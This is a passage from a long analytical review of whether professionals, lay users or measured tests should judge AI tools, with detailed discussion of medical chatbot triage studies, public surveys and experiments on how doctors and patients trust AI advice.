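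The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken, so ignoring good advice probably does more harm now. But the tournaments included no lay users, so Gor and colleagues could not show that lay users would have judged the agents better. Professionals' errors weaken their claim to decide, but they are not a reason to let anyone else decide instead.

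### Income and status

Supporters of letting users decide also point out that a professional who assesses a tool may be competing with it for work. A radiologist who says that software should never read scans alone protects both patients and her own job, and patients cannot tell which matters more to her.

There is little evidence that self-interest shapes professionals' judgement of AI. Dietvorst and colleagues noticed that people were more willing to bet on a model's forecasts over another participant's than over their own, and suggested that people may be more averse to an algorithm that threatens to replace them. But they were comparing separate experiments, and their participants had no jobs at stake.

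There is better evidence that relying on AI can lower a person's professional status. Medical Economics' *Physicians who use AI face a 'competence penalty,' Johns Hopkins study finds* (2025) reports that clinicians rated colleagues as less competent for relying on AI in their decisions. The penalty was smaller, but still present, when a doctor used AI only to check her own decision. In the experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers used AI less because they expected a manager to mark them down for it. Fellow workers did penalise reliance on AI when they ranked real profiles, and someone whose accuracy was 10 points lower could still rank higher by having relied on it less.

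These findings explain why a professional might hide her use of a tool, but not why she might believe it makes mistakes. Neither study measured the effect of income. A direct test would be to have doctors paid per consultation and doctors on a salary rate the same tool on the same cases.

Self-interest can also lead people to favour a tool. A clinic that earns more when software speeds up its scans has a motive to approve software that its patients fear. A saver who uses a free chatbot instead of paying an adviser $1,500 also has reason to hope that the chatbot is good.

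### When the public refuses a tool

If users should decide, their decisions to reject a tool count as much as their decisions to use it. People have long disputed how to regulate risks, such as nuclear power and pesticides, that the public fears but experts accept.

Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, reviews the psychologist Paul Slovic's work on why experts and lay people rank dangers differently. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency found that radioactive waste was among the public's greatest worries, while its own experts did not rank it at all. The experts ranked radon gas in homes high, but it was near the bottom of the public's list.

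Slovic argued that experts and lay people disagree about risk because experts mostly count expected deaths, while lay people also consider other features of a risk. Lay people object more to risks that are new, could cause a catastrophe or seem unfairly shared, and to risks that they dread, did not choose or cannot control. Slovic regarded these concerns as reasonable values that experts leave out, and called the lay view a "rival rationality".

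His account would explain why someone might trust a chatbot but fear a hospital's software. She chooses to open the chatbot and can close it, but she rarely chooses the program that reads her scan. Even if both err equally often, she is consistent in accepting the chatbot and objecting to the hospital's software, because she consented only to the chatbot.

Sunstein accepts that such factors matter and that regulators should consider them, but he doubts that they explain most of the disagreement. Slovic's participants rated each hazard on scales that the researchers supplied, rather than volunteering these reasons themselves. People who already thought a hazard killed many people might have given it bad ratings on every scale. The rankings are also hard to explain by values, since smoking came 9th among 90 hazards and marijuana 85th, although both are largely voluntary.

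Sunstein thinks people often simply get the facts wrong. They judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, so they overestimate deaths from tornadoes and homicide and underestimate deaths from asthma and diabetes. They also overlook benefits. He cites an example from Howard Margolis, another critic of Slovic, in which New York parents demanded that schools remove asbestos, although experts thought the risk small. The parents' attitude changed once the work closed the schools for weeks. Sunstein concludes that policy should usually follow the evidence about actual risk.

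The legal scholar Dan Kahan recalled on the website Cultural Cognition (2016) that Sunstein had proposed giving more power over risk to expert agencies insulated from politics. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues objected to this proposal in *Fear of Democracy* (2005). In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006), Kahan and Slovic argue that people's ideas of how society ought to work shape their judgements of risk, and that this is true of experts as well. A government committed to democracy therefore can't dismiss the public's fears as errors of reasoning. But Kahan and his co-authors concede in *Fear of Democracy* that expert cost-benefit analysis may protect the law from a divisive fight over whose vision of society should win, and they call for procedures that are both rational and respectful of different cultural outlooks.

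A hospital could partly separate mistakes from values by telling patients how an AI tool performed and then asking again whether they object to its use. Objections that disappear were probably mistakes about reliability, while those that remain probably express something else, such as many breast-clinic patients' preference for a radiologist. The test is limited because, on Kahan's argument, people may believe or doubt the hospital's figures according to their outlook. Even so, it would give the hospital a better reason to override a fear than the fact that its radiologists don't share it.

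### Costs to others, and consent to a misjudged risk

The case for letting users decide depends on their bearing the consequences of their choices, but other people often share those consequences. A parent who follows a chatbot's advice is choosing for a child. If a chatbot drafts an invalid will for a woman, her heirs have to deal with the problem. A man whose chatbot mistakes an infection for an allergy may infect his colleagues.

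Suppose a legal mistake would cost the user $1,000 and other people $4,000. If he uses the free tool instead of a $200 lawyer, the chance of a mistake rises by 8 percentage points, which costs him $80 on average and other people $320. He is $120 better off, while everyone together, including him, is $200 worse off. More accurate information about the tool wouldn't change his choice, because it is already sensible for him.

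Refusal can harm others as well. A woman who declines to let AI read her own scan makes a choice about her own care. But if enough women object and the screening programme drops the software, the programme will miss any tumours that the software would have caught in women who would have accepted it.

Consent is also weak when people misjudge the risk. A user who thinks the tool errs in 5% of cases, when it errs in 18%, has agreed to less than a third of the risk she runs. Having something to lose may make her more careful, but only up to a point. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people with access to AI advice almost stopped admitting that they didn't know an answer, although the advice was usually wrong. With nothing at stake, they answered more questions than people without AI and got fewer right. When the experimenters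 rewarded accuracy, people sought the advice less and answered more accurately, but were only somewhat more willing to withhold an answer.

Defenders of user choice can reply that people who misjudge a risk should be given better information. A company could tell users that people like them err in 18% of cases with the tool and 10% with a professional, and leave the choice to them. A user who has those figures and would bear most of the harm from her own mistakes is in a good position to choose. But neither she nor her doctor can work out the 18% from their own experience, so someone has to test the tool with lay users first.

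## The case for letting measured performance decide

An institution may not need to choose between the professionals' opinion of a tool and the public's if it can test the tool with the people who will use it. Supporters of letting measured performance decide regard both opinions as predictions about how often the tool will err. A doctor's distrust of a chatbot and a patient's faith in it may both be reasonable guesses, but neither is needed once someone has counted the chatbot's errors.

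Disagreement still helps, because it shows a regulator where to test. If doctors and patients expect very different error rates, at least one group is far off, and the test result overrides whichever group it contradicts. If AI support helped radiologists find more cancers on mammograms without more false alarms, as it did in a large Swedish trial, a hospital would use it despite its patients' fears, and it would reject software that failed the test even if every radiologist liked it.

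### Formulas against professionals

The position owes much to Meehl's 1954 review, which compared how accurately statistical formulas and professionals predict outcomes. The comparison was limited to cases where both had the same facts about a person and only a few outcomes were possible.

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1943 study in which college counsellors predicted first-year students' grades. An equation predicted the same grades using only an aptitude test score and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both of these, plus more test scores, an interviewer's notes, an eight-page form and a conversation with the student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

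Grove and Meehl summarise 136 such studies of health and human behaviour. The formula was clearly better in 64, the professionals were clearly better in 8, and the two were about equal in 64. A clear difference meant a gap at least as large as that between 50% and 60% accuracy. Most of the studies gave the professionals extra information, and neither training nor experience made much difference to how they compared with the formula. In the full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) found that professionals were clearly better in 6% to 16% of studies, depending on the method of analysis.

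Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that the way researchers score predictions almost guarantees this result. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical files, and 70 of them will stay out of trouble after release. A formula that predicts success for all 100 is right 70 times. A parole officer who has only the files and tries to pick out the 30 who will reoffend must guess. On average she is right about 49 of the 70 and 9 of the 30, or 58 in all. Anyone who wants the highest average accuracy should therefore follow the formula unless she knows something it leaves out.

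Professionals often know relevant facts that a formula leaves out. In Meehl's example, a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but a clinician knows that the professor has just broken his leg. Meehl accepted that clinicians notice such exceptions, but replied that someone should count how often they are right when they call a case exceptional. He concluded that "always the actuary will have the final word".

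Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for the problem that the choice of measure settles which procedure is best. If the measure leaves out something that matters to patients, the winning procedure will leave it out too. Meehl didn't want to replace professionals altogether, and thought they were indispensable for open-ended questions.

A chatbot's medical advice falls partly outside Meehl's question. A parole board eventually learns who reoffended, and a college learns what grades its students got. When someone asks a chatbot whether to see a doctor, it replies with a paragraph of advice, and usually nobody records what happened next. Testers therefore have to invent a patient, decide what advice is right, and score the chatbot's answer.

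### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team of doctors and researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, began testing how well it could triage, or decide how urgently a patient needs care. They published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026).

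Clinicians wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one with test results and measurements as well. The team ran each of the 60 cases under 16 conditions by varying the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to getting care. This produced 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters:

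- A: monitor the problem at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

The prompt told the AI tool to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions. Three doctors on the team had worked out the correct letters from medical guidelines, allowing either of two adjacent letters in half the cases.

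Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning it rated them as less urgent than they were. That figure comes from only 4 of the 60 cases, the ones where D, the emergency rating, was the sole correct answer. The 4 cases covered two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes. The researchers tested each case under 16 conditions, and ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent C in 33 of the 64 responses. It made 28 of these errors in the 32 responses about asthma and only 5 in the 32 about ketoacidosis.

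After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team added tests of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health correctly chose D in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 gives 33 errors in 192, or about one in six. Across the whole original test, 46 of 960 responses under-triaged the case, or about 5%. Yet *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds*, a Pulse article for British family doctors, says the chatbot under-triaged more than half of all its test cases. A doctor who distrusts ChatGPT Health because of that sentence is relying on a misreported test rather than her own experience.

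The failures are still worrying. The asthma patient had wheezed for 12 hours despite four inhaler doses, and in one version of the case his test results suggested that his breathing was starting to fail. ChatGPT Health identified the warning signs but still advised him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Its stated confidence would not have helped him much, since in cases with a single correct answer it averaged 76% when the tool was wrong and 79% when it was right. The tool also often made the opposite mistake. When patients could safely have stayed at home, 65% of its responses advised them to see a doctor.

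OpenAI objected to the method. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said that it had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not to give a verdict on a single message. It added that few people had access yet and that it was still improving the tool.

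A reviewer for the journal had already made similar points, saying that real patients don't write such prompts and that a forced letter might hide more careful advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had not tried other wordings and that a fixed format made the responses comparable. They also argued that real patients would probably get worse results because they leave things out.

### The same cases in a different format

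Ramaswamy and colleagues published their cases and correct answers, so other researchers could examine OpenAI's objection. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues ran the 60 cases, without the added variations, on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They compared four ways of asking and answering. For the patient-style versions, an AI model rewrote each case as a patient might describe it, without adding or removing facts, and a doctor checked the result.

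| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage on the four emergencies | Accuracy on all 60 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original format, with a letter | 17% | 81.8% |
| Original | Free text | 35% | 80.6% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 50% | 78.7% |
| Patient-style | One letter | 21% | 84.4% |

The under-triage rate on the four emergencies tripled when the researchers changed the wording and let the models answer freely. Overall accuracy fell by only about 3 points, since four of 60 cases have little effect on the average.

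Every emergency that the models under-triaged in free text received the score C, but some of this advice was more urgent than C suggests. For the ketoacidosis patient without test results, the models typically advised checking blood sugar and ketones at once, being seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't get them. The scale has no letter for same-day care. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also converted all the free-text answers into letters. The researchers had told them to score the main recommendation and ignore what the patient should do if things got worse.

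Requiring a model to answer with a letter could also make it look worse. In a separate experiment with newly written cases, Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested five models on one asthma case, running each model 25 times in each format. Three models chose the emergency letter in 0%, 16% and 24% of runs, but recommended emergency care every time when they could answer in words. The other two recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

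Models scored 6.4 points higher on patient-style messages than on the exam format in that experiment, and the researchers argued in an earlier version of the paper that the format, not the models' ability, caused the failures. After natural wording and free answers lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 78.7% on the original 60 cases, they narrowed their conclusion and changed the title.

The replication doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. The researchers could not test it because OpenAI did not offer it in Australia, where they were based. In the original study, it had made one error on the versions of the four emergencies that they used, so the six models' 17% error rate should be compared with 25%, not 52%. The format may have changed the models' advice as well as how that advice scored, and the design cannot separate the two effects. In every format, most responses to the asthma case without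 test results did not send the patient to the emergency department.

OpenAI was therefore right that the test's format affects the score, but the new results don't support the idea that natural messages would have raised it. Ramaswamy and colleagues found a real weakness on one kind of asthma attack, but 52% is not a general rate at which chatbots miss emergencies.

### Doctors choose the cases, the scale and the answers

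The 52% rate is a difficulty for people who want measurement to replace professional opinion, because it depended mostly on doctors' choices. They chose an asthma attack and ketoacidosis as the emergencies, and the rate was much lower once they added stroke and meningitis. They also chose a scale that jumps from "within 24 to 48 hours" to "now".

The answer key mattered just as much. A doctor who checked answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department at once. If the key had accepted C for asthma, ChatGPT Health would have failed in 5 of 64 responses, or 8%, instead of 52%. The three doctors who wrote the key had worked from published guidelines and agreed closely, scoring 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so one other doctor's dissent is not a good reason to change it. But most of the 52% failure rate depends on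 one disputed judgement about one scenario.

Definitions have a similar effect in other studies. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, reports under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and suggests the lowest rate may come from a stricter definition that counted only harmful errors.

When a panel of doctors writes the answers for a test, the test cannot reveal a case in which the chatbot was right and the panel was wrong, because any disagreement counts as the chatbot's error. It therefore cannot fairly assess a lay user's suspicion that doctors are too cautious or too dismissive. Meehl could find that formulas beat professionals because he could check both against what happened. To avoid this problem with chatbots, testers need outcomes, such as which patients turned out to be seriously ill, or how long a saver's money lasts when a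 researcher simulates a lifetime of following the advice.

Supporters of measured performance can reply that other people can at least inspect how a test reached its result. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could find out which choices changed the score because the original team had published its cases, prompts and answers. Nobody can examine a doctor's general impression that chatbots are dangerous, or a user's impression that they work, in the same way.

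### Testing a model and testing its use

A model's score on a well-written case also differs from the result a worried person will get. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite a review of 39 medical benchmarks in which models scored 84% to 90% on tests of knowledge but only 45% to 69% on tests closer to clinical practice.

Researchers including Andrew Bean at Oxford University gave participants medical scenarios to discuss with a chatbot, then asked them what was wrong and what to do about it. Participants identified the condition only about a third of the time and chose the right next step 43% of the time, as Riddle (2026) reports in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*. Two participants described the same dangerous headache. One called it the worst he had ever had, and the chatbot told him to go to the emergency department. The other left out that detail, and the chatbot told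 her to take aspirin and stay at home. OpenAI replied that the study had used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since dealt with some of the problems.

A doctor would probably have asked the second patient how bad the headache was. A chatbot could ask too, and OpenAI's defence of ChatGPT Health depends on it doing so. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' free-text test, 37% of answers asked the patient a question and 60% gave advice that depended on information the patient had not yet provided. But the test ended before any patient could reply. The researchers call a test with scripted replies the most important experiment missing from this field.

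*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) is a partial measure of how well a model advises patients. Its 500 cases come from real or mock consultations and patients' messages. The model receives each patient's information in one to three stages and writes a free-text reply at each stage, based on the information so far. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then classifies the reply as a request for more information, advice on self-care, a recommendation to see a doctor, or a recommendation to get urgent care.

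Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on 269 of these stages. When the right response was to ask for more information, the models did so only 19% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and clear about what to do raised this to 33.5%. When they didn't ask, they most often recommended a non-urgent visit to a doctor. These results weaken OpenAI's defence, because a conversation can correct a patient's omissions only if the chatbot notices them. The study didn't test ChatGPT Health, though, which may ask more questions.

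The *CARE-Bench* results also show why better measurement would not end every disagreement. With the short instruction, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend a doctor to 5.5% of patients who needed one, but recommended one to 56.9% of those who didn't need it or hadn't yet said enough. Gemini Pro had the reverse pattern, with 63.7% and 14.6%. Suppose that 10 in every 100 users need a doctor:

| Model | Patients missed | Unneeded or premature referrals |
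|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.6 of 10 | 51 of 90 |
| Gemini Pro | 6.4 of 10 | 13 of 90 |

GPT-5.5 catches about 6 more patients but makes 38 extra referrals. It is the better choice only if missing one patient is worse than making about 6.5 unneeded referrals. Testing can measure the two error rates, but someone has to decide how many unneeded referrals are as bad as one missed illness. A patient who can't get an appointment, a doctor with a crowded waiting room and an insurer may give different answers.

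*CARE-Bench* relies less on senior doctors than the ChatGPT Health test did. GPT-5.5 drafted the cases and labels from the source consultations, a doctoral student in public health checked the ones that raised doubts, and a medical trainee reviewed those that required clinical judgement. Hua and colleagues warn that a good score does not establish that a model is clinically safe. Real patients may also be vaguer than those in the written cases, or refuse to answer.

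Testers can also include lay people in the scoring. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) describes a test of emergency triage tools that covers how well they communicate with patients as well as whether they choose the right level of urgency. Some of the raters had no medical training, but they were healthy young graduate students, and the researchers want future tests to include people of different ages, with chronic illnesses and with varying knowledge of health. Patients can judge better than doctors whether they understood an answer, but doctors still have to judge whether it was right.

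The difference between a tool and its use matters just as much for software that professionals operate. A program that reads mammograms well by itself may not help much if radiologists rely on it too little, and may do harm if they rely on it too much. So a hospital that wants to answer its patients' fears should measure how many cancers its radiologists find with and without the software.

Even a well-designed test goes out of date. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran their main test over three days in January and noted that updates might change the results. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a later comparison on respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk responses. The questions were different, so this doesn't prove that ChatGPT has improved. But a regulator who relied on the January figure in December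 might be judging a version that is no longer available. Measured performance can settle a dispute only if someone keeps measuring, for example by repeating the test at each stage of a tool's release.

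## Medicine: how well doctors and patients judge AI

Tests can measure how often a medical AI tool makes mistakes, but the harm from those mistakes depends on whether doctors and patients notice them. Researchers have polled both groups about medical AI, and have also shown them right and wrong answers in experiments to see which they believe. The experiments are better evidence of how well people judge the tools.

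### What patients and doctors say about health chatbots

In a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 US adults, 34% used chatbots for at least one health reason (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A quarter of all adults used them to diagnose symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Of the people who used chatbots for health, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and 5% not helpful.

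How much these users seem to trust chatbots depends on what they are asked. KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March. Among those who had used AI for advice on their physical health in the past year, 69% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. But Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* that only 18% of people who got health information from chatbots called it extremely or very accurate, while another 58% called it somewhat accurate. Among people who got health information from doctors and other health care providers, 65% rated it highly accurate.

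These results are consistent, since someone who thinks a chatbot is somewhat accurate may well trust it a fair amount. The typical user seems to think chatbots are decent but worse than a doctor, which is not obviously unreasonable. Trust is higher among people who often turn to chatbots for health information, 45% of whom thought that information was highly accurate, compared with 13% of less frequent users.

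In the KFF poll, only 18% of people who used AI for health said a major reason was that they thought it was as good as a doctor, while 65% wanted quick advice, 19% couldn't afford to see a provider, and 18% had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Among users under 30, 38% cited the lack of a provider or appointment. For people who couldn't see a doctor, AI should be compared with a web search or no advice, because those were their alternatives.

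In a second poll, of 2,480 adults in May, KFF (2026) found that 56% were confident they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true or false. The figure was 69% among people who used AI for health at least monthly and 51% among the rest.

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 American physicians in January and February for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). The AMA's summary, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, reports that 81% used AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023, and that more than three quarters thought it improved their ability to care for patients. They most often used it to summarise research and write up notes, so they may not trust it to diagnose.

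Doctors were warier of patients using AI than of using it themselves. They generally supported patients using it for general questions about health and medicines, but nearly half strongly opposed patients using it to interpret radiology or pathology results. In KFF's first poll, 19% of adults had used AI for a similar purpose, to explain medical tests, lab results or diagnoses. A doctor can consistently use a chatbot herself and object when her patient does, because she can check its account of a scan against the scan and her patient may not be able to.

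Zocdoc, which books medical appointments, commissioned a survey of 1,000 patients and 1,000 health care providers. According to Zocdoc's *The Health Secret 1 in 5 Patients Keep From Their Doctors*, 88% of patients felt confident about what to do next after consulting AI, while 83% of providers had needed to correct misinformation that patients got from it. Zocdoc benefits when people see doctors, so it has an interest in findings that make chatbots look like a poor substitute.

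The 83% includes every provider who had ever corrected such a mistake, so a doctor who has done it once counts the same as one who does it every day. Doctors also do not see the people who took a chatbot's advice and stayed at home, whether the advice was right or wrong. Still, 77% of the providers felt positive about patients using AI for medical questions, and 60% preferred it to a traditional web search. Among patients, 62% accepted that AI can create a false sense of security.

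### Patients rating right and wrong answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025) tested whether lay people can tell good medical answers from poor ones. The researchers took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on the website HealthTap and had an AI model answer them too. The model was of the GPT-3 generation, which is far weaker than today's chatbots. Four doctors judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". Based on their ratings, 56% of the answers counted as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy.

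In three experiments, 300 members of the public read a mix of these AI answers and the HealthTap doctors' answers. They could not tell who had written what. They guessed correctly 50% to 53% of the time, and were as confident in their wrong guesses as in their right ones. They rated the high-accuracy AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers. They rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, and were often willing to follow potentially harmful advice in them. Medical experts also rated AI answers above doctors' answers when they did not know the source.

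Part of the explanation is how the HealthTap doctors wrote. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor answered "No" and explained, in clipped sentences, that the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. The model replied in one smooth sentence that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. Participants found the AI answers slightly easier to understand, and readers who can't judge the medical content have little besides clarity to go on.

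The "low accuracy" group could also include answers that no doctor had called wrong. For example, it included any answer that one doctor called accurate and three called "maybe" accurate. The labels covered only the AI answers, and some of the HealthTap answers might have received the same label.

*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) had a more reassuring result. The study showed 115 people, mostly from Germany, Britain and Switzerland, ten correct and five incorrect chatbot replies about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's high fever. Accuracy was the strongest predictor of trust, and people rated the incorrect replies about two points lower on a seven-point scale. Age, confidence in understanding health information and past use of chatbots made no clear difference.

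Participants still missed many of the mistakes. On average, 75% thought a correct reply was accurate, and 23% thought an incorrect one was. The share who thought an incorrect reply was accurate ranged from 11% for heartburn to 36% for the headache.

The studies' results probably differ because they used different kinds of mistake. Shekar and colleagues' model made its own errors, on subjects from surgery to drug interactions, and some were subtle enough that doctors answered "maybe". Denecke and Gabarron asked an AI tool to write inaccurate replies about common problems that they expected participants to understand. They also decided which replies were wrong without a clinician's check, and mistakes that researchers can identify without medical help may be easier for the public to recognise.

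The order of the replies also helped participants notice contradictions, because on each problem the wrong reply came between two right ones. A patient who asks a chatbot a question usually gets only one answer and has nothing to compare it with.

Accuracy made some difference in Shekar and colleagues' study too, since the high-accuracy AI answers beat the doctors' answers more clearly than the low-accuracy ones did. Lay people can probably recognise bad advice about heartburn much better than bad advice about mixing medicines.

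Even users with the skill that Denecke and Gabarron measured would be a poor safeguard against a good chatbot's errors. Their participants judged 58% of the wrong replies to be inaccurate, but also 14% of the right ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. At those rates, users would catch 58 of its 100 errors and reject more than 120 of its correct answers, so about two thirds of the answers they distrusted would be right. Their distrust of an answer would therefore be a weak sign that it was wrong, though it would still identify errors better than chance.

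In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) found one reason why people reject correct advice. They registered their main hypotheses in advance and had 1,502 US adults read advice to fictional people. They told participants that the advice came from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. The advice was always accurate, but only one of its two versions matched what most people expect. For chest discomfort, the expected advice was to seek emergency care at once, while the surprising advice was to treat acid reflux, because the details of the case made a heart attack unlikely.

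Participants rated the credibility of the nurse's advice at 3.53 on a five-point scale, ChatGPT's at 3.21 and the AI nurse's at 3.13. Shekar and colleagues' participants had preferred AI answers when they didn't know the source, so the public's preference can depend on knowing who gave the advice. Whether the advice was expected mattered about as much as who gave it. Expected advice scored 3.46 and surprising advice 3.12, and the gap was wider for chest discomfort (0.48) than for a question about diet and cholesterol (0.20).

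People were therefore most suspicious of surprising advice when a mistake could have been fatal. That caution is understandable, but a chatbot that correctly reassured someone with chest discomfort would lose credibility for it. A company that tuned its chatbot to users' ratings could end up rewarding unnecessary referrals, which were already a common fault of ChatGPT Health in the Mount Sinai test.

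Some trust in medical AI also reflects distrust of doctors. Landrum and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". Those who agreed more strongly tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, though the correlation was weak (0.18) and did not appear for ChatGPT. To the extent that people trust a tool because they are disappointed with doctors, their trust is evidence about medicine rather than about how reliable the tool is.

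### Doctors with an AI adviser

Doctors know far more medicine than the participants in these studies, but they too can misjudge an AI tool's advice. In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?* (2021), Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues had 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians diagnose cases with an AI system that gave both right and wrong advice. Both groups diagnosed less accurately with wrong advice than with no advice. The researchers traced many of the errors to doctors who did not question their own reasoning or did not examine the system's advice closely enough.

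Today's language models can also give reasons and cite sources, which may make their mistakes more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built an assistant called CORA that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and shows the passages it used. They gave 16 multiple-choice questions to each of 46 doctors from 21 countries who worked in dermatology. The doctors first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and judged whether each cited passage supported it. They could then change their own answer.

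CORA raised the doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones, and only one of the 46 doctors did worse with its help. The doctors accepted 64.3% of CORA's useful corrections (relative AI reliance, or RAIR) and kept 64.6% of their right answers when CORA was wrong (relative self-reliance, or RSR). Participants in the earlier dermatology task ignored far more good advice but were misled less often.

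The averages hide a large difference between cases where a doctor thought that at least one passage supported CORA's answer and cases where she thought none did:

| Did a passage seem to support CORA's answer? | Doctor wrong, CORA right | Doctor switched (RAIR) | Doctor right, CORA wrong | Doctor kept own answer (RSR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 121 | 93 (76.9%) | 23 | 8 (34.8%) |
| No | 50 | 17 (34.0%) | 25 | 23 (92.0%) |
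| All cases | 171 | 110 (64.3%) | 48 | 31 (64.6%) |

Doctors resisted wrong answers 92% of the time when no passage seemed to support them, but 34.8% of the time when one did. A passage can seem to support a wrong answer because it discusses the right disease or drug, even though it lacks the fact that settles the question. The doctors did not reliably notice when that fact was missing.

The 34.8% comes from only 23 decisions, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random. A doctor who already doubted her answer may have been readier to see support for CORA's, in which case the passage was not what changed her mind. Some of the overall improvement may also have come from taking a second look, because every doctor answered twice and none had ordinary reference books instead of CORA.

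CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open model the researchers chose because a hospital can run it on its own computers. When the researchers used GPT-5 instead, CORA answered 93% of a larger set of benchmark questions correctly. Doctors with a stronger model would therefore see fewer wrong answers, but they might become less used to looking for them.

CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the doctors would have scored higher by copying it every time. They kept 31 right answers when CORA was wrong, but failed to correct 61 errors when CORA was right and changed 6 right answers that CORA agreed with. If they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or CORA had it, they would have scored 94%.

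This is weak evidence for replacing dermatologists with CORA, because the questions included the relevant facts, whereas a dermatologist has to examine the patient and decide what to ask. It is better evidence against the common assumption in hospital policy that a tool becomes safe once a doctor checks its answers. The doctors caught about two thirds of the mistakes they were in a position to catch, and only about a third when the tool seemed to offer proof.

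### One chatbot, judged by patients and their doctors

Patients and doctors rarely judge the same AI tool on the same cases, but they did in a study at a Boston clinic, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). Google's chatbot AMIE, which runs on Gemini 2.5, interviewed 100 patients by text in the days before an urgent care appointment and suggested possible diagnoses. Each patient's doctor then received the transcript and a summary.

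Patients were highly satisfied and thought better of AI after the conversation than before it, and the doctors found that the material helped them prepare. Both groups' approval roughly matched AMIE's measured performance. In 90% of cases, its list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis recorded in the patient's notes eight weeks later. Three clinicians who did not know whether the work was AMIE's or the doctors' rated the diagnoses as similar in quality. They rated the treatment plans as similarly safe and appropriate, but found the doctors' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

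Much of this agreement may reflect how closely people supervised AMIE. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and a physician watched every conversation, ready to stop it. The physician then corrected any errors with patients before they rated the experience, so the satisfied patients were rating AMIE together with a doctor. The doctors had also seen AMIE's suggestions before they settled on their own diagnoses, so the two sets of diagnoses were not independent. Most of the research team worked for Google. The study is not evidence that patients would judge AMIE as well if they used it alone at home.

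### Breast screening, where patients are the warier group

Doctors are often more willing than patients to use AI in breast screening, as the Serbian focus groups suggested. The strongest evidence on what the software does comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Gommers and colleagues published its full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. For half of the women, two radiologists read each mammogram in the usual way. For the others, software scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of these scans, and two read those with the highest risk scores.

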